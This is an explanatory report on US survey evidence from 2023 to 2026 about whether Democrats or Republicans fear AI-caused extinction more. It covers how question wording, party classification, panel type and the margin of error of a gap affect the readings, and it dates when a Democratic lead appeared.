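# Democrats, Republicans and Fear of AI Catastrophe: US Survey Evidence, 2023 to 2026

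## How do polls measure a partisan gap in fear of AI catastrophe?

YouGov, a British polling firm, has asked Americans whether they are concerned that artificial intelligence might end the human race. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that political views made little difference in 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. The latest figures are 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

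The partisan gap is the percentage of Democrats who give an answer minus the percentage of Republicans who give it. A positive gap means Democrats are more concerned, and a negative gap means Republicans are. The ideological gap is calculated the same way for liberals and conservatives. YouGov's figures give an ideological gap of −3 points in 2023 and +17 in 2026. Parity means the gap is too small to distinguish from zero in that poll.

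Two competent pollsters can subtract one party's percentage from the other's and get quite different gaps in the same month. They may have asked about different fears, or recruited people and sorted them into parties differently, or one may have drawn an unrepresentative sample by chance.

### Extinction, loss of control and general concern

An extinction question is about whether AI could end the human race or threaten its survival. In the version it has repeated most, YouGov asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". A loss-of-control question is about AI acting on its own against people or escaping human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked whether AI models would act on their own to harm people. A general-concern question doesn't mention catastrophe. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI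 "in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

A person can answer these questions differently without contradiction. A worker who expects to lose her job to a chatbot may say she is "more concerned than excited" without ever having thought about extinction. Answers to the two catastrophe questions can also differ. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose which worried them more, 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Many of those who fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of people misusing AI.

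Some researchers deliberately combine different types of AI risk in one measure. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of political persuasion by AI, scores perceived AI risk by combining agreement with four statements, which cover job losses, losing control over our lives, military escalation and existential threats. That is reasonable for the study's purposes, but a party difference in the score could come entirely from the statement about jobs.

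The answer format also matters, and can even reverse the sign of a gap. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents chose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. AI was picked by 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans, a gap of −6 points. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans. With only three picks, a Democrat can be as afraid of AI as a Republican and still not choose it.

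### Concern and probability

Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a think tank and research consultancy, argued in *U.S. Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk* (2023) that "How concerned are you" is several questions at once. Respondents might take it to be about how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may well answer "very concerned" because the end of the human race would be very bad. Another respondent may think extinction fairly likely but answer "not very concerned" because it seems centuries away.

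Some people think a catastrophe is likely but aren't concerned about it. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

Rethink Priorities asked about the likelihood of extinction separately from worry. It estimated that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. When asked about daily life, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Compared with the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned, these numbers seem to cast serious doubt on the concern question.

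YouGov also asked how likely extinction from AI was, with no time limit, and 44% called it at least somewhat likely, almost the same as the 46% who were concerned about it. So most of the drop to 22% in the Rethink Priorities poll probably has little to do with the word "concerned". Likely causes are that poll's deadline and its answer scale, which let cautious people choose "slightly likely" instead of "moderately likely". More recently, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely. There is no single true percentage who "fear AI extinction", because the result depends heavily on how the pollster asks the question.

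Polls measure the partisan gap in concern more reliably than the level of concern in either party, as long as Democrats and Republicans interpret "concerned" the same way. If both interpret it loosely, both percentages rise, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the inflation. The gap is harder to interpret if only one party's reading of the word changes. If concern rises only among Democrats, for example, more of them may think a catastrophe is probable, or their estimates may be unchanged and saying they worry about AI may have become normal for Democrats. A concern question cannot distinguish between these explanations, but asking the same people how probable they think a catastrophe is could help.

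### Party, leaners, ideology and past vote

Most pollsters ask people which party they identify with. When the AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group that commissions polls, did this, 34% of respondents said they thought of themselves as Democrats, 34% as Republicans, 27% as independents and 5% as something else. It then asked the last two groups which of the two parties they leaned towards. Independents who name a party are leaners, and pollsters disagree about how to classify them.

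Whether a poll counts leaners with their party greatly changes the size of its groups. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does, which leaves 157 independents in a sample of 1,320. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 436 of 1,128 people were in the independent column. Adding leaners to the parties will shrink the gap if they hold milder versions of their party's views, but they may not. It also makes the party groups larger, which reduces sampling error.

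Ideology groups respondents differently from party. A moderate Democrat counts toward the partisan gap but not toward the gap between liberals and conservatives. The two gaps can still be similar. On one yes-or-no item in a May 2026 poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026), the partisan gap was −9 points (70% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans) and the ideological gap was −10 (68% of liberals, 78% of conservatives). But the gaps can also differ, so a liberal–conservative figure from one year and a Democrat–Republican figure from another do not show a trend.

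Pollsters can also divide people by past vote. In YouGov's pick-three question about extinction, 14% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 18% of Donald Trump's chose AI, a gap of −4, compared with −6 by party in the same table. Dividing people by past vote leaves out everyone who didn't vote, but it avoids the problem that people sometimes change which party they identify with. If Republicans who worried about AI started calling themselves independents, concern among the remaining Republicans would fall and the gap would grow, even if nobody changed their mind about AI. Pollsters partly guard against this by adjusting their samples. YouGov uses the party each respondent named around the November 2024 election, and Quinnipiac University (2026) uses party benchmarks from its own recent polls along with the 2024 result.

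### Opt-in and probability panels

A probability panel is a pool of people whom the pollster recruited by random sampling. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes one such panel. The research organisation NORC draws households at random from a national list, so that each has a known chance of selection, and then follows up with them by mail, email, telephone and home visits. An opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, is a pool of volunteers. For its second poll of April 2023, YouGov drew a random sample of people from a large Census Bureau survey and picked panel members to match them. It then weighted the result, counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample resembled the country.

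Volunteers may still not resemble everyone else, as PBS explains in its guide to polls. People who join online panels presumably spend more time online, which could well affect their view of AI. The evidence on the direction of this effect is mixed. Rethink Priorities, which also used an online pool, found that where infrequent internet users differed from others, they tended to be more concerned about AI. YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about extinction than people who never used them. Such a bias matters less when measuring the gap between parties, because it cancels out if it is the same size in both, but it would still distort the gap if it affected Democratic volunteers more than Republican ones.

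The polling firm Langer Research points out that, strictly, a margin of error requires a probability sample. Pollsters who use opt-in samples publish margins anyway, assuming that a matched and weighted sample behaves much like a random one.

### The margin of error of a gap

A margin of error of plus or minus 3 points at the 95% confidence level means that, if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true value (Pew Research Center, *5 key things to know about the margin of error*). The published margin is for the whole sample. Margins for party groups are wider because the groups are smaller. In an example from AAPOR (2022), the American pollsters' professional association, a poll of 1,000 adults has a margin of 3 points overall but 5 points for both its 400 Republicans and its 360 Democrats.

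A gap contains the errors of both groups. The political scientist Charles Franklin made the general point in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls* (2002): the margin for a difference is not the margin that pollsters print. For two separate groups of people, the standard error of a difference, as given in statistics notes from Lancaster University, leads to this 95% margin:

1.96 × √( p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂ )

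Here p₁ is the share of Democrats giving the answer and n₁ is the number of Democrats in the poll; p₂ and n₂ are the corresponding figures for Republicans. The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

Suppose a poll of 1,000 people includes 320 Democrats, 320 Republicans and the rest independents, and about 45% of each party is concerned.

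- Each group contributes 0.45 × 0.55 / 320, or about 0.00077.
- The sum is about 0.00155, and its square root about 0.039.
- Multiplied by 1.96, that is 0.077, or roughly 8 points.

A reported gap of +6 is therefore compatible with anything from about −2 to +14.

Pew advises doubling the published margin of error when comparing two candidates in one sample, because overestimating support for one tends to mean underestimating support for the other. This advice doesn't apply to the gap between Democrats and Republicans, because they are separate groups of respondents and their errors partly cancel.

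A change in the gap is even harder to detect, because it involves two gaps and four groups of people. With two polls of this size, the margin of error on the change is 7.7 × √2, or about 11 points.

Weighting widens both margins of error. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent could count for nearly a hundred times as much as another. A poll of 1,128 people would have a margin of 2.9 points without weighting, and YouGov's adjusted figure is 3.8, about 1.3 times as wide. If the same factor holds inside the party groups, the 8 points in the example become 10 and the 11 become 14. Langer Research warns that many published margins leave this adjustment out. On YouGov's pick-three question, weighting raises the margin on the −6 gap from about 5.5 points to about 7, so the apparent Republican lead can't be distinguished from parity.

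After accounting for weighting, about one in three polls of 1,000 people would show a gap of 5 points or more in either direction even if the parties did not really differ. If Democrats really were 5 points more concerned, only about one in six would show a gap big enough to pass the test. A single poll of this size can easily miss a modest gap or show one that doesn't exist. The 20-point swing in YouGov's ideological gap is harder to attribute to chance because it is well above 14 points.

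### Repeated questions

Pew Research Center notes that a series of polls moving steadily in one direction can be evidence of a real trend, even when each step is within the margin of error. The polls must ask the same question, and Pew's guidance is to keep the same wording and a similar place in the questionnaire. YouGov (2025) repeated its question about AI and extinction, and found that 37% of all adults were concerned in March 2025 and 43% that June. With margins of error near 4 points in each poll, the 6-point rise is only just large enough to be statistically significant. In March 2026, YouGov asked nearly the same question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. That 9-point gap doesn't belong in the AI series, because respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

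An even better way to measure change is to re-interview the same people. In 2026, Annenberg re-interviewed 1,241 of its respondents after four months. Comparing the two full samples gave an estimated 11.8-point rise in opposition to local data centres, with a 95% range of 6.9 to 16.6. Tracking the same individuals gave an estimate of 12.5 points, with a narrower range of 9.0 to 16.1.

The same words can change in meaning over time. *Comparability of Measurement in Public Opinion Polls* treats this as one of the most serious threats to survey measurement, with the same effect as a change of wording. "AI" is an obvious candidate, since respondents in 2023 had seen much less of it than respondents in 2026. A repeated question is still the best available evidence of change, but Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes long-run comparable data on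 attitudes to AI as rare, with most surveys providing only a snapshot.

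## Did Democrats and Republicans differ in 2023?

Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in their fear of extinction from AI, and where a poll did show a difference, Republicans were usually slightly more worried. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, includes about ten polls from 2023 that asked whether AI could end or endanger humanity. Only five polls provide usable splits by party, ideology or past vote, and each worded its question differently.

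### The first extinction polls

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. Of these, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, while 13% weren't sure. The poll took place shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development.

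Critics on social media and in the press had doubts about the order of the questions. YouGov had just asked respondents whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported the pause. The pause question quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made respondents more concerned.

So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about the pause to after those on extinction. The poll first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, whatever the cause, and how concerned people were about that. It then asked about AI as one of nine possible causes. The 10% who said AI could not possibly end the human race skipped the question about concern, so nobody had to assume that it could.

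In the second poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again a total of 46%. The question order in the first poll therefore probably hadn't inflated concern by much, though the new order may have inflated it equally, because it had respondents thinking about the end of humanity from the start. Some of the concern seems to have come from the questions themselves. Before YouGov named any causes, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, less than the 46% who were then concerned about extinction from AI. Logically, anyone concerned about extinction from AI should also be concerned about extinction in general. YouGov attributes the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one that includes it.

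AI came fifth of the nine causes. More Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons (66%), world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) ending humanity. AI was well ahead of an asteroid impact (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%).

Concern also varied a lot with age. In the second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Much of this gap had little to do with AI, since almost the same shares were concerned about human extinction in general (62% and 29%).

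Pollsters disagreed on whether older or younger people were more worried. Monmouth University (2023) telephoned a random sample of 805 adults on 26–30 January and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". 55% were very or somewhat worried, up from 44% in 2015. Older people were more worried, at 61% of those aged 55 and over compared with 46% of those under 35, but that difference barely exceeds its margin of error of about 14 points. YouGov found younger people more worried, and its age difference was twice as large and appeared in both April polls. Rethink Priorities' survey the same month also found that older people thought extinction from AI less likely.

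Monmouth's release breaks down worry about extinction by age and by attention to AI news, but not by party. The sample was also too small for a party breakdown to settle much. The published margin of error is 5.7 points for the whole sample, and it would be roughly 15 points for the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

YouGov's larger April poll is much better suited to comparing the parties, because with more than 20,000 respondents it could have detected a gap of 2 or 3 points. YouGov's article on the April polls covers age and use of AI tools but not party. People who looked through the party breakdown at the time saw no meaningful difference. They were judging by eye, but a gap of even 6 or 7 points would have been easy to see. Republicans are on average older than Democrats, and older people in this poll were less concerned. If the two parties were equally concerned overall, Republicans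 were probably slightly more concerned than Democrats of the same age.

### The liberal–conservative baseline

YouGov compares its 2026 results with 2023 figures of 42% for liberals and 45% for conservatives. It gives only the year for the earlier figures, and it asked the question at least three times that year, including in the two April polls and on 20 November. In the November poll, YouGov (2023) found that 18% of 1,989 adults were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, a total of 43%.

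The baseline fits November better than April. Roughly 60% of American adults call themselves liberal or conservative, and the other 40% are moderates or unsure. If 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about extinction, April's total of 46% would require about half of the remaining adults to be concerned, which would make moderates more worried than either side. November's total of 43% would require only about 42% of them. This isn't proof, since moderates may have been the most worried group in April.

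If the ideological gap of −3 came from the large April poll, it would be a small but real conservative lead, because the margin of error on the gap would be a little over 2 points. In a sample the size of November's, the margin is about 7 points, and the gap would be indistinguishable from zero.

### Splits by party

The clearest party figures come from YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a survey of 2,000 adult citizens on 1–5 June. YouGov asked whether they agreed with a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had published at the end of May. Many AI researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence statement, which called for the world to make reducing the danger of extinction from AI a priority, along with threats like nuclear war and pandemics. Among Democrats, 55% agreed, compared with 54% of both independents and Republicans. In both parties, 21% disagreed and 26% strongly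 agreed.

That is a partisan gap of +1, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Agreeing with the sentence doesn't necessarily mean being afraid, since a person can think a remote risk deserves a government's attention without worrying about it. About a quarter of each party said they weren't sure.

The AI Policy Institute followed in July with a YouGov poll of 1,001 registered voters. In it, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to *Poll*, a news item from the Florida radio station WIOD. The 3-point gap is well within its margin of error, which is around 8 points for a poll of this size.

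The percentages are much higher than YouGov's 46% in April, and the answer scale probably explains a good deal of the difference. AI Impacts lists the answers as 24% extremely concerned about a threat to human existence, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. The first three add up to 76%, which closely matches the party figures, so the people said to "believe" in the threat are almost certainly everyone who was at least somewhat concerned. The scale also lacked the answer "not very concerned", which 23% of adults chose in YouGov's large April poll, so someone with a faint worry had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all".

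The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in showing Congress a high level of agreement in both parties. In its poll, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence and 11% disagreed, compared with 55% and 18% in YouGov's own June poll. The institute polled registered voters, who may differ from citizens in general, but that can't fully explain the gap, because only 61% of Joe Biden's 2020 voters and 56% of Donald Trump's agreed in June. The similarity between the parties is easier to trust than the level of agreement, because YouGov also found it in June without the institute's involvement.

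In April, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults from Prolific, an online pool of paid survey-takers. (Its report gives both 14 and 21 April as the date.) It then used a statistical model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered. The model estimates how answers vary with characteristics such as age, sex, education and party, predicts an answer for each type of person, and averages these predictions, weighted by each type's share of the population.

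When respondents picked the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war. AI was the choice of 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans. Climate change complicates this comparison, as it does in YouGov's later pick-three question. Democrats chose climate change far more often than Republicans, and Rethink Priorities' Jamie Elsey and David Moss thought some of the Republicans who passed over it had chosen AI instead. The 3-point gap may therefore reflect Republicans' views on climate change. Answers to a question about how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life varied little between demographic groups, and the small differences that Elsey and Moss singled out were by education and income.

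### Trump voters in May

One poll doesn't fit the pattern of near-equality. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults online from 9 to 15 May. According to the Reuters story in Daily Maverick (2023), a South African news site, 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2020, 70% agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Biden's voters.

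The gap between Biden's and Trump's voters is therefore −10 points. Its margin of error is about 5 points, even on cautious assumptions about how many respondents had voted, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Nor does the difference seem to come from dividing people by past vote instead of party. YouGov's June poll gave both breakdowns, and there the division by vote moved the gap the other way, from +1 between the parties to +5 between Biden's and Trump's voters. (Neither figure is distinguishable from zero.)

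The wording is a more plausible explanation. According to Ipsos's summary, as quoted by AI Impacts, three in five Americans believed the "uncontrollable effects of AI could be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future". The statement combines extinction with loss of control, and "humankind's future" is vague. A respondent could agree while thinking of social decay, or of machines that leave people with nothing to do, without having extinction in mind.

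In 2023, Republicans had a more negative view of AI in general than Democrats did. In YouGov's June poll, 40% of Republicans said its overall effect on society was negative, compared with 29% of Democrats, but the two groups differed very little on a later question about extinction. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans were also more likely to express concern in Pew Research Center's surveys in those years. Answers to a loosely worded statement about humanity's future would reflect more of this general distrust than answers to a question that explicitly mentions human extinction.

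Religion could also have contributed. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* reported that evangelical Christians in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were more concerned than other respondents, and white evangelicals vote heavily Republican. But religion wouldn't explain why the same voters didn't stand out in June, when YouGov asked explicitly about extinction.

### A pause and a regulator

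The parties already disagreed in 2023 about some of the remedies. Monmouth found that 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices. That gap of +34 is too large to attribute to chance, even with Monmouth's small sample. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April and found more support overall (70% in favour, 21% against), and Democrats were again more supportive than Republicans.

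Democrats were not, however, more likely than Republicans to support a pause in AI development. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, and found no difference by political identity. In June, YouGov asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", which 63% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats supported. The gap was larger among 2020 voters, with 70% of Trump voters and 57% of Biden voters in favour.

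The two pollsters' results on the pause may differ because they described it differently. Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders had signed the open letter and that others objected, while YouGov's June question mentioned neither. In April, YouGov had tested three wordings on random thirds of its sample, and support stayed between 57% and 61%. Wording therefore seems to have had little effect on overall support, though it could have moved Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions.

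Elsey and Moss suggested that people might have understood the pause as something companies would impose on themselves, whereas an agency like the FDA plainly means more government. That would explain why Republicans rejected the regulator even though they were at least as uneasy about AI as Democrats. It also fits with what AI Impacts concluded from a review of the polls in September 2023, that support for regulation was similar in the two parties. Monmouth's 34-point gap contradicts that conclusion if "regulation" means a new federal agency, but much less so if it means any check on the industry.

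The regulator question shows that respondents in 2023 could divide by party on AI when a question touched something they already disagreed about, such as the size of government. The similar answers on extinction therefore can't simply mean that AI was too new for party to matter.

### Parity or a slight Republican lead

The table puts the five splits side by side.

| Date in 2023 | Poll | Sample | Answer | Democratic side | Republican side | Gap |
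|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | 3% | 6% | −3 |
| 9–15 May | Reuters/Ipsos | 4,415 adults | AI could threaten humanity | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) | −10 |
| 1–5 June | YouGov | 2,000 adult citizens | Extinction risk should be a global priority | 55% | 54% | +1 |
| July | AI Policy Institute | 1,001 registered voters | At least somewhat concerned about a threat to human existence | 75% | 78% | −3 |
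| Probably November | YouGov | Probably 1,989 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |

Four of the five gaps are negative. If the parties did not really differ, at least four of the five gaps would still have the same sign by chance about three times in eight. The sizes of the gaps are more informative than their signs, and only the Reuters/Ipsos gap is clearly too big to be chance. That gap also comes from the question that is least specifically about extinction.

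Democrats and Republicans therefore seem to have been about equally concerned about extinction itself. A Republican lead of 2 or 3 points is quite possible, but polls of 1,000 or 2,000 people couldn't have detected it. On looser questions about AI and humanity's future, Republicans were probably more concerned, perhaps by as much as 10 points. A Democratic lead has the least support. The largest in any of these polls was 5 points, between Biden's and Trump's voters in June on a question about priorities, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

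## When did a gap appear between 2024 and mid-2026?

Democrats and Republicans were still about equally concerned when YouGov asked about AI ending the human race in March 2025. The first clear gap, with Democrats 9 points more concerned, appeared a year later in YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), the survey that asked about "a technology" instead of AI.

### Overall concern

Americans' concern about extinction from AI fell from 2023 to 2024, then rose in 2025. YouGov found 46% of adults very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, 43% that November, 39% in March 2024 and 36% in its December 2024 results. The share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% by the end of June, with 16% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2025).

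Adults under 30 account for much of the fall. The share of them who were concerned fell from 60% in April 2023 to 38% in March 2024 and 27% in March 2025. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 30% to 35% over the same two years. Under-30s are roughly a fifth of adults, so their 33-point drop takes about 7 points off the national figure, which fell by 9.

In the December 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all adults, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. That doesn't fit very well with the idea that young people stopped worrying about AI because they got used to it.

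### Parity in March 2024 and March 2025

In March 2024, YouGov found that 40% of Democrats, 43% of Republicans and 35% of independents were concerned about AI ending the human race. The gap of −3 points (Democrats minus Republicans) matches the gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's 2023 figures. The sample included 384 Democrats and 311 Republicans, so the partisan gap has a margin of error of about 10 points after allowing for weighting.

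The same people differ more when divided by their 2020 vote, with 36% of Biden voters and 44% of Trump voters concerned. That gap of −8 points is just within its 9-point margin of error. But it is close to the −10 that Reuters/Ipsos found between the same two groups in May 2023, so Trump's voters may well have been somewhat more worried than Biden's at this stage.

A year later, the lead had shifted from Republicans to Democrats, but at 3 points it was well within the margin of error of about 10 points. In March 2025, YouGov found that 38% of Democrats, 38% of independents and 35% of Republicans were concerned. Among 2024 voters, 40% of Harris voters and 38% of Trump voters were concerned.

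YouGov had also moved the question within the questionnaire. In 2024 it came straight after a question about whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In 2025 it followed questions about 15 possible harms, including deepfakes, job losses and new weapons, and a question about whether respondents knew anyone who had lost work to AI. This could have affected the answers, although overall concern changed by only 2 points.

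The March 2025 results contain one hint that the parties had started to separate. The share of Republicans who were "not at all concerned" rose from 18% to 29% in a year, while the share of Democrats fell from 23% to 16%. The gap on that answer (Democrats minus Republicans) went from +5 to −13, a change of 18 points, which is more than its margin of error of about 12. This is weak evidence, because the question had five possible answers and the largest of five differences will often look significant by chance. In the 2026 technology survey, the gap on the same answer was only −5.

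### "A technology" in early 2026

YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March 2026. Overall, 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The share was 46% among Democrats, 40% among independents and 37% among Republicans. The 9-point gap between Democrats and Republicans has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

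This gap counts as clear partly because the sample was nearly twice as large as in the two earlier polls. A gap of +9 in March 2024 or March 2025 would have been within YouGov's margin of error. The gap by past vote was smaller in 2026. 46% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters were concerned, and that gap of +6 was within the margin of error of 6.5.

Most of these people probably had AI in mind. Just before the extinction question, YouGov asked how likely it was that a technology would become more intelligent than people, which hardly suggests anything except AI. Earlier questions had also named AI, alongside computers, smartphones and social media.

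Few respondents seem to have counted nuclear weapons, the obvious alternative, as "a technology". In April 2023, 66% of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, so the total should have been much higher than 41% if people had included them.

Climate change is harder to rule out. In the same YouGov survey, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effects on the environment. Someone who blames technology for climate change could reasonably say that it might end the human race. If about one Democrat in eleven answered this way but would otherwise have been unconcerned, that would be enough to produce the whole 9-point gap.

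The survey's other answers are evidence against another possible explanation, that Democrats are quicker to say they are "concerned" about anything. YouGov asked about technology's effects on 25 areas of life, and Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about social relationships (62% of each) and physical health (56% of each). Republicans were more concerned about moral values, by 75% to 63%.

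The parties also had similar views on how capable machines would become. Among Democrats, 66% thought a technology was already more intelligent than people or was likely to be eventually, as did 67% of Republicans. They differed more in their concern about the end of humanity, mostly because 30% of Democrats were "somewhat concerned", compared with 24% of Republicans. The shares who were "very concerned" were 16% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans, a difference within the margin of error, and 16% of both Harris and Trump voters.

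Young people's views again seem to have changed the most. Among under-30s, 45% were concerned about a technology ending humanity, compared with 27% who were concerned about AI in March 2025. No other age group's figure differed by more than a point between the two surveys. The comparison is rough because the wording changed, but an 18-point difference is about twice its margin of error. Young adults lean Democratic, so their renewed worry probably contributed to the partisan gap, but only slightly. Even if the share of under-30s were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, an 18-point rise in that age group would widen the gap by only about 2 points.

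### Other questions about catastrophe

Pollsters asked about AI catastrophe in several other ways during this period, and the results don't form a series with YouGov's concern question.

In August 2025, YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and Republicans picked AI slightly more often than Democrats. This is poor evidence that Republicans were still more worried about AI, because Democrats used more of their picks on climate change and a pandemic (35% of Democrats picked a pandemic, compared with 19% of Republicans).

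Two months later, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true at some point. Of these adults, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, including 20% who thought it very likely, and 63% expected AI to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it.

These numbers are high, but the responses to the other predictions on the list are a reason for caution. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must therefore have thought it likely both that AI would stay below human intelligence and that it would become too intellectually advanced to control. It's possible to believe both, but it seems doubtful that a quarter of Americans had thought it through. Majorities rated all five predictions likely, including the hopeful one that AI would help cure cancer and stop climate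 change. Respondents also couldn't answer "not sure", as around 15% usually do on YouGov's question about concern.

The AI Policy Institute asked about a threat to human existence in July 2023, but its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters has no extinction question. The closest item in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) is a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should make sure this risk is addressed. 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed, while 6% of each group disagreed.

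The gap of +5 is within the margin of error of about 7 points. This is weak evidence of parity, because the statement combines a claim about danger with a demand on Congress, and respondents had to accept or reject both together. More than 80% of each party agreed, which also left little room for a gap. The institute also polled voters in competitive House districts and Senate states in January and February 2026, but its announcement, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), focuses on support for regulation and gives no figure for extinction.

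### Dating the gap

The table lists the extinction readings in order. Rows with dashes give the overall percentage only.

| Dates | Poll | Sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–18 March 2024 | YouGov | 1,073 adult citizens | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 39% | 40% | 43% | −3 (±10) |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | YouGov | 1,110 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% | – | – | – |
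| 5–7 March 2025 | YouGov | 1,132 adult citizens | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% | 38% | 35% | +3 (±10) |
| 27–30 June 2025 | YouGov | 1,112 adult citizens | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% | – | – | – |
| 14–16 August 2025 | YouGov | 1,128 adult citizens | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | 12% | 18% | −6 (±7) |
| 23–27 October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | 1,770 adults | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | – | – | – |
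| 18 February–1 March 2026 | YouGov | 2,177 adult citizens | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% | 46% | 37% | +9 (±7) |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | Jain (*The Argument*) | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | – | – | – |

The three partisan gaps from YouGov's concern questions are −3, +3 and +9 points, a rise of 6 points a year. Each yearly rise is well within its margin of error. The total rise of 12 points is about the same size as its margin, so chance could barely explain that too.

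Grouping respondents by past vote gives a slightly stronger result. The gap between Democratic and Republican voters went from −8 to +2 to +6, and the total change of 14 points is larger than its margin of error of about 11. The same respondents produced both sets of figures, so this isn't independent confirmation. The first poll also groups people by their 2020 vote and the other two by their 2024 vote, and the last poll has the different wording. Still, the result makes it more likely that there had been a real change by early 2026.

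Republican concern was 8 points lower in 2025 than in 2024, and Democratic concern was 8 points higher in 2026 than in 2025. Either difference could be due to chance, so the percentages for each party don't show which party's views changed.

No party figures for YouGov's exact question are available between March 2025 and September 2026, when the gap between liberals and conservatives was +17. Overall concern rose by 6 points between March and June 2025, but YouGov's article on the June poll doesn't divide the rise by party. If every group's concern rose equally, the partisan gap stayed at about +3. If the whole rise came from Democrats, who are around a third of adults, their concern rose by about 18 points to 56%, and the gap reached about +21. The second scenario is extreme, but a gap between +3 and +21 could easily have opened that spring.

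The gap could have begun before March 2025, because a reading of +3 with a margin of 10 points is compatible with a true gap anywhere from −7 to +13. It most likely appeared between March 2025 and February 2026, assuming most people who worried about "a technology" meant AI. Without that assumption, the polls only show that a gap had appeared by September 2026.

### Few voters put AI first

In the June 2026 poll by the magazine *The Argument*, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely. Jain reported that only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction possible but didn't rank AI that highly.

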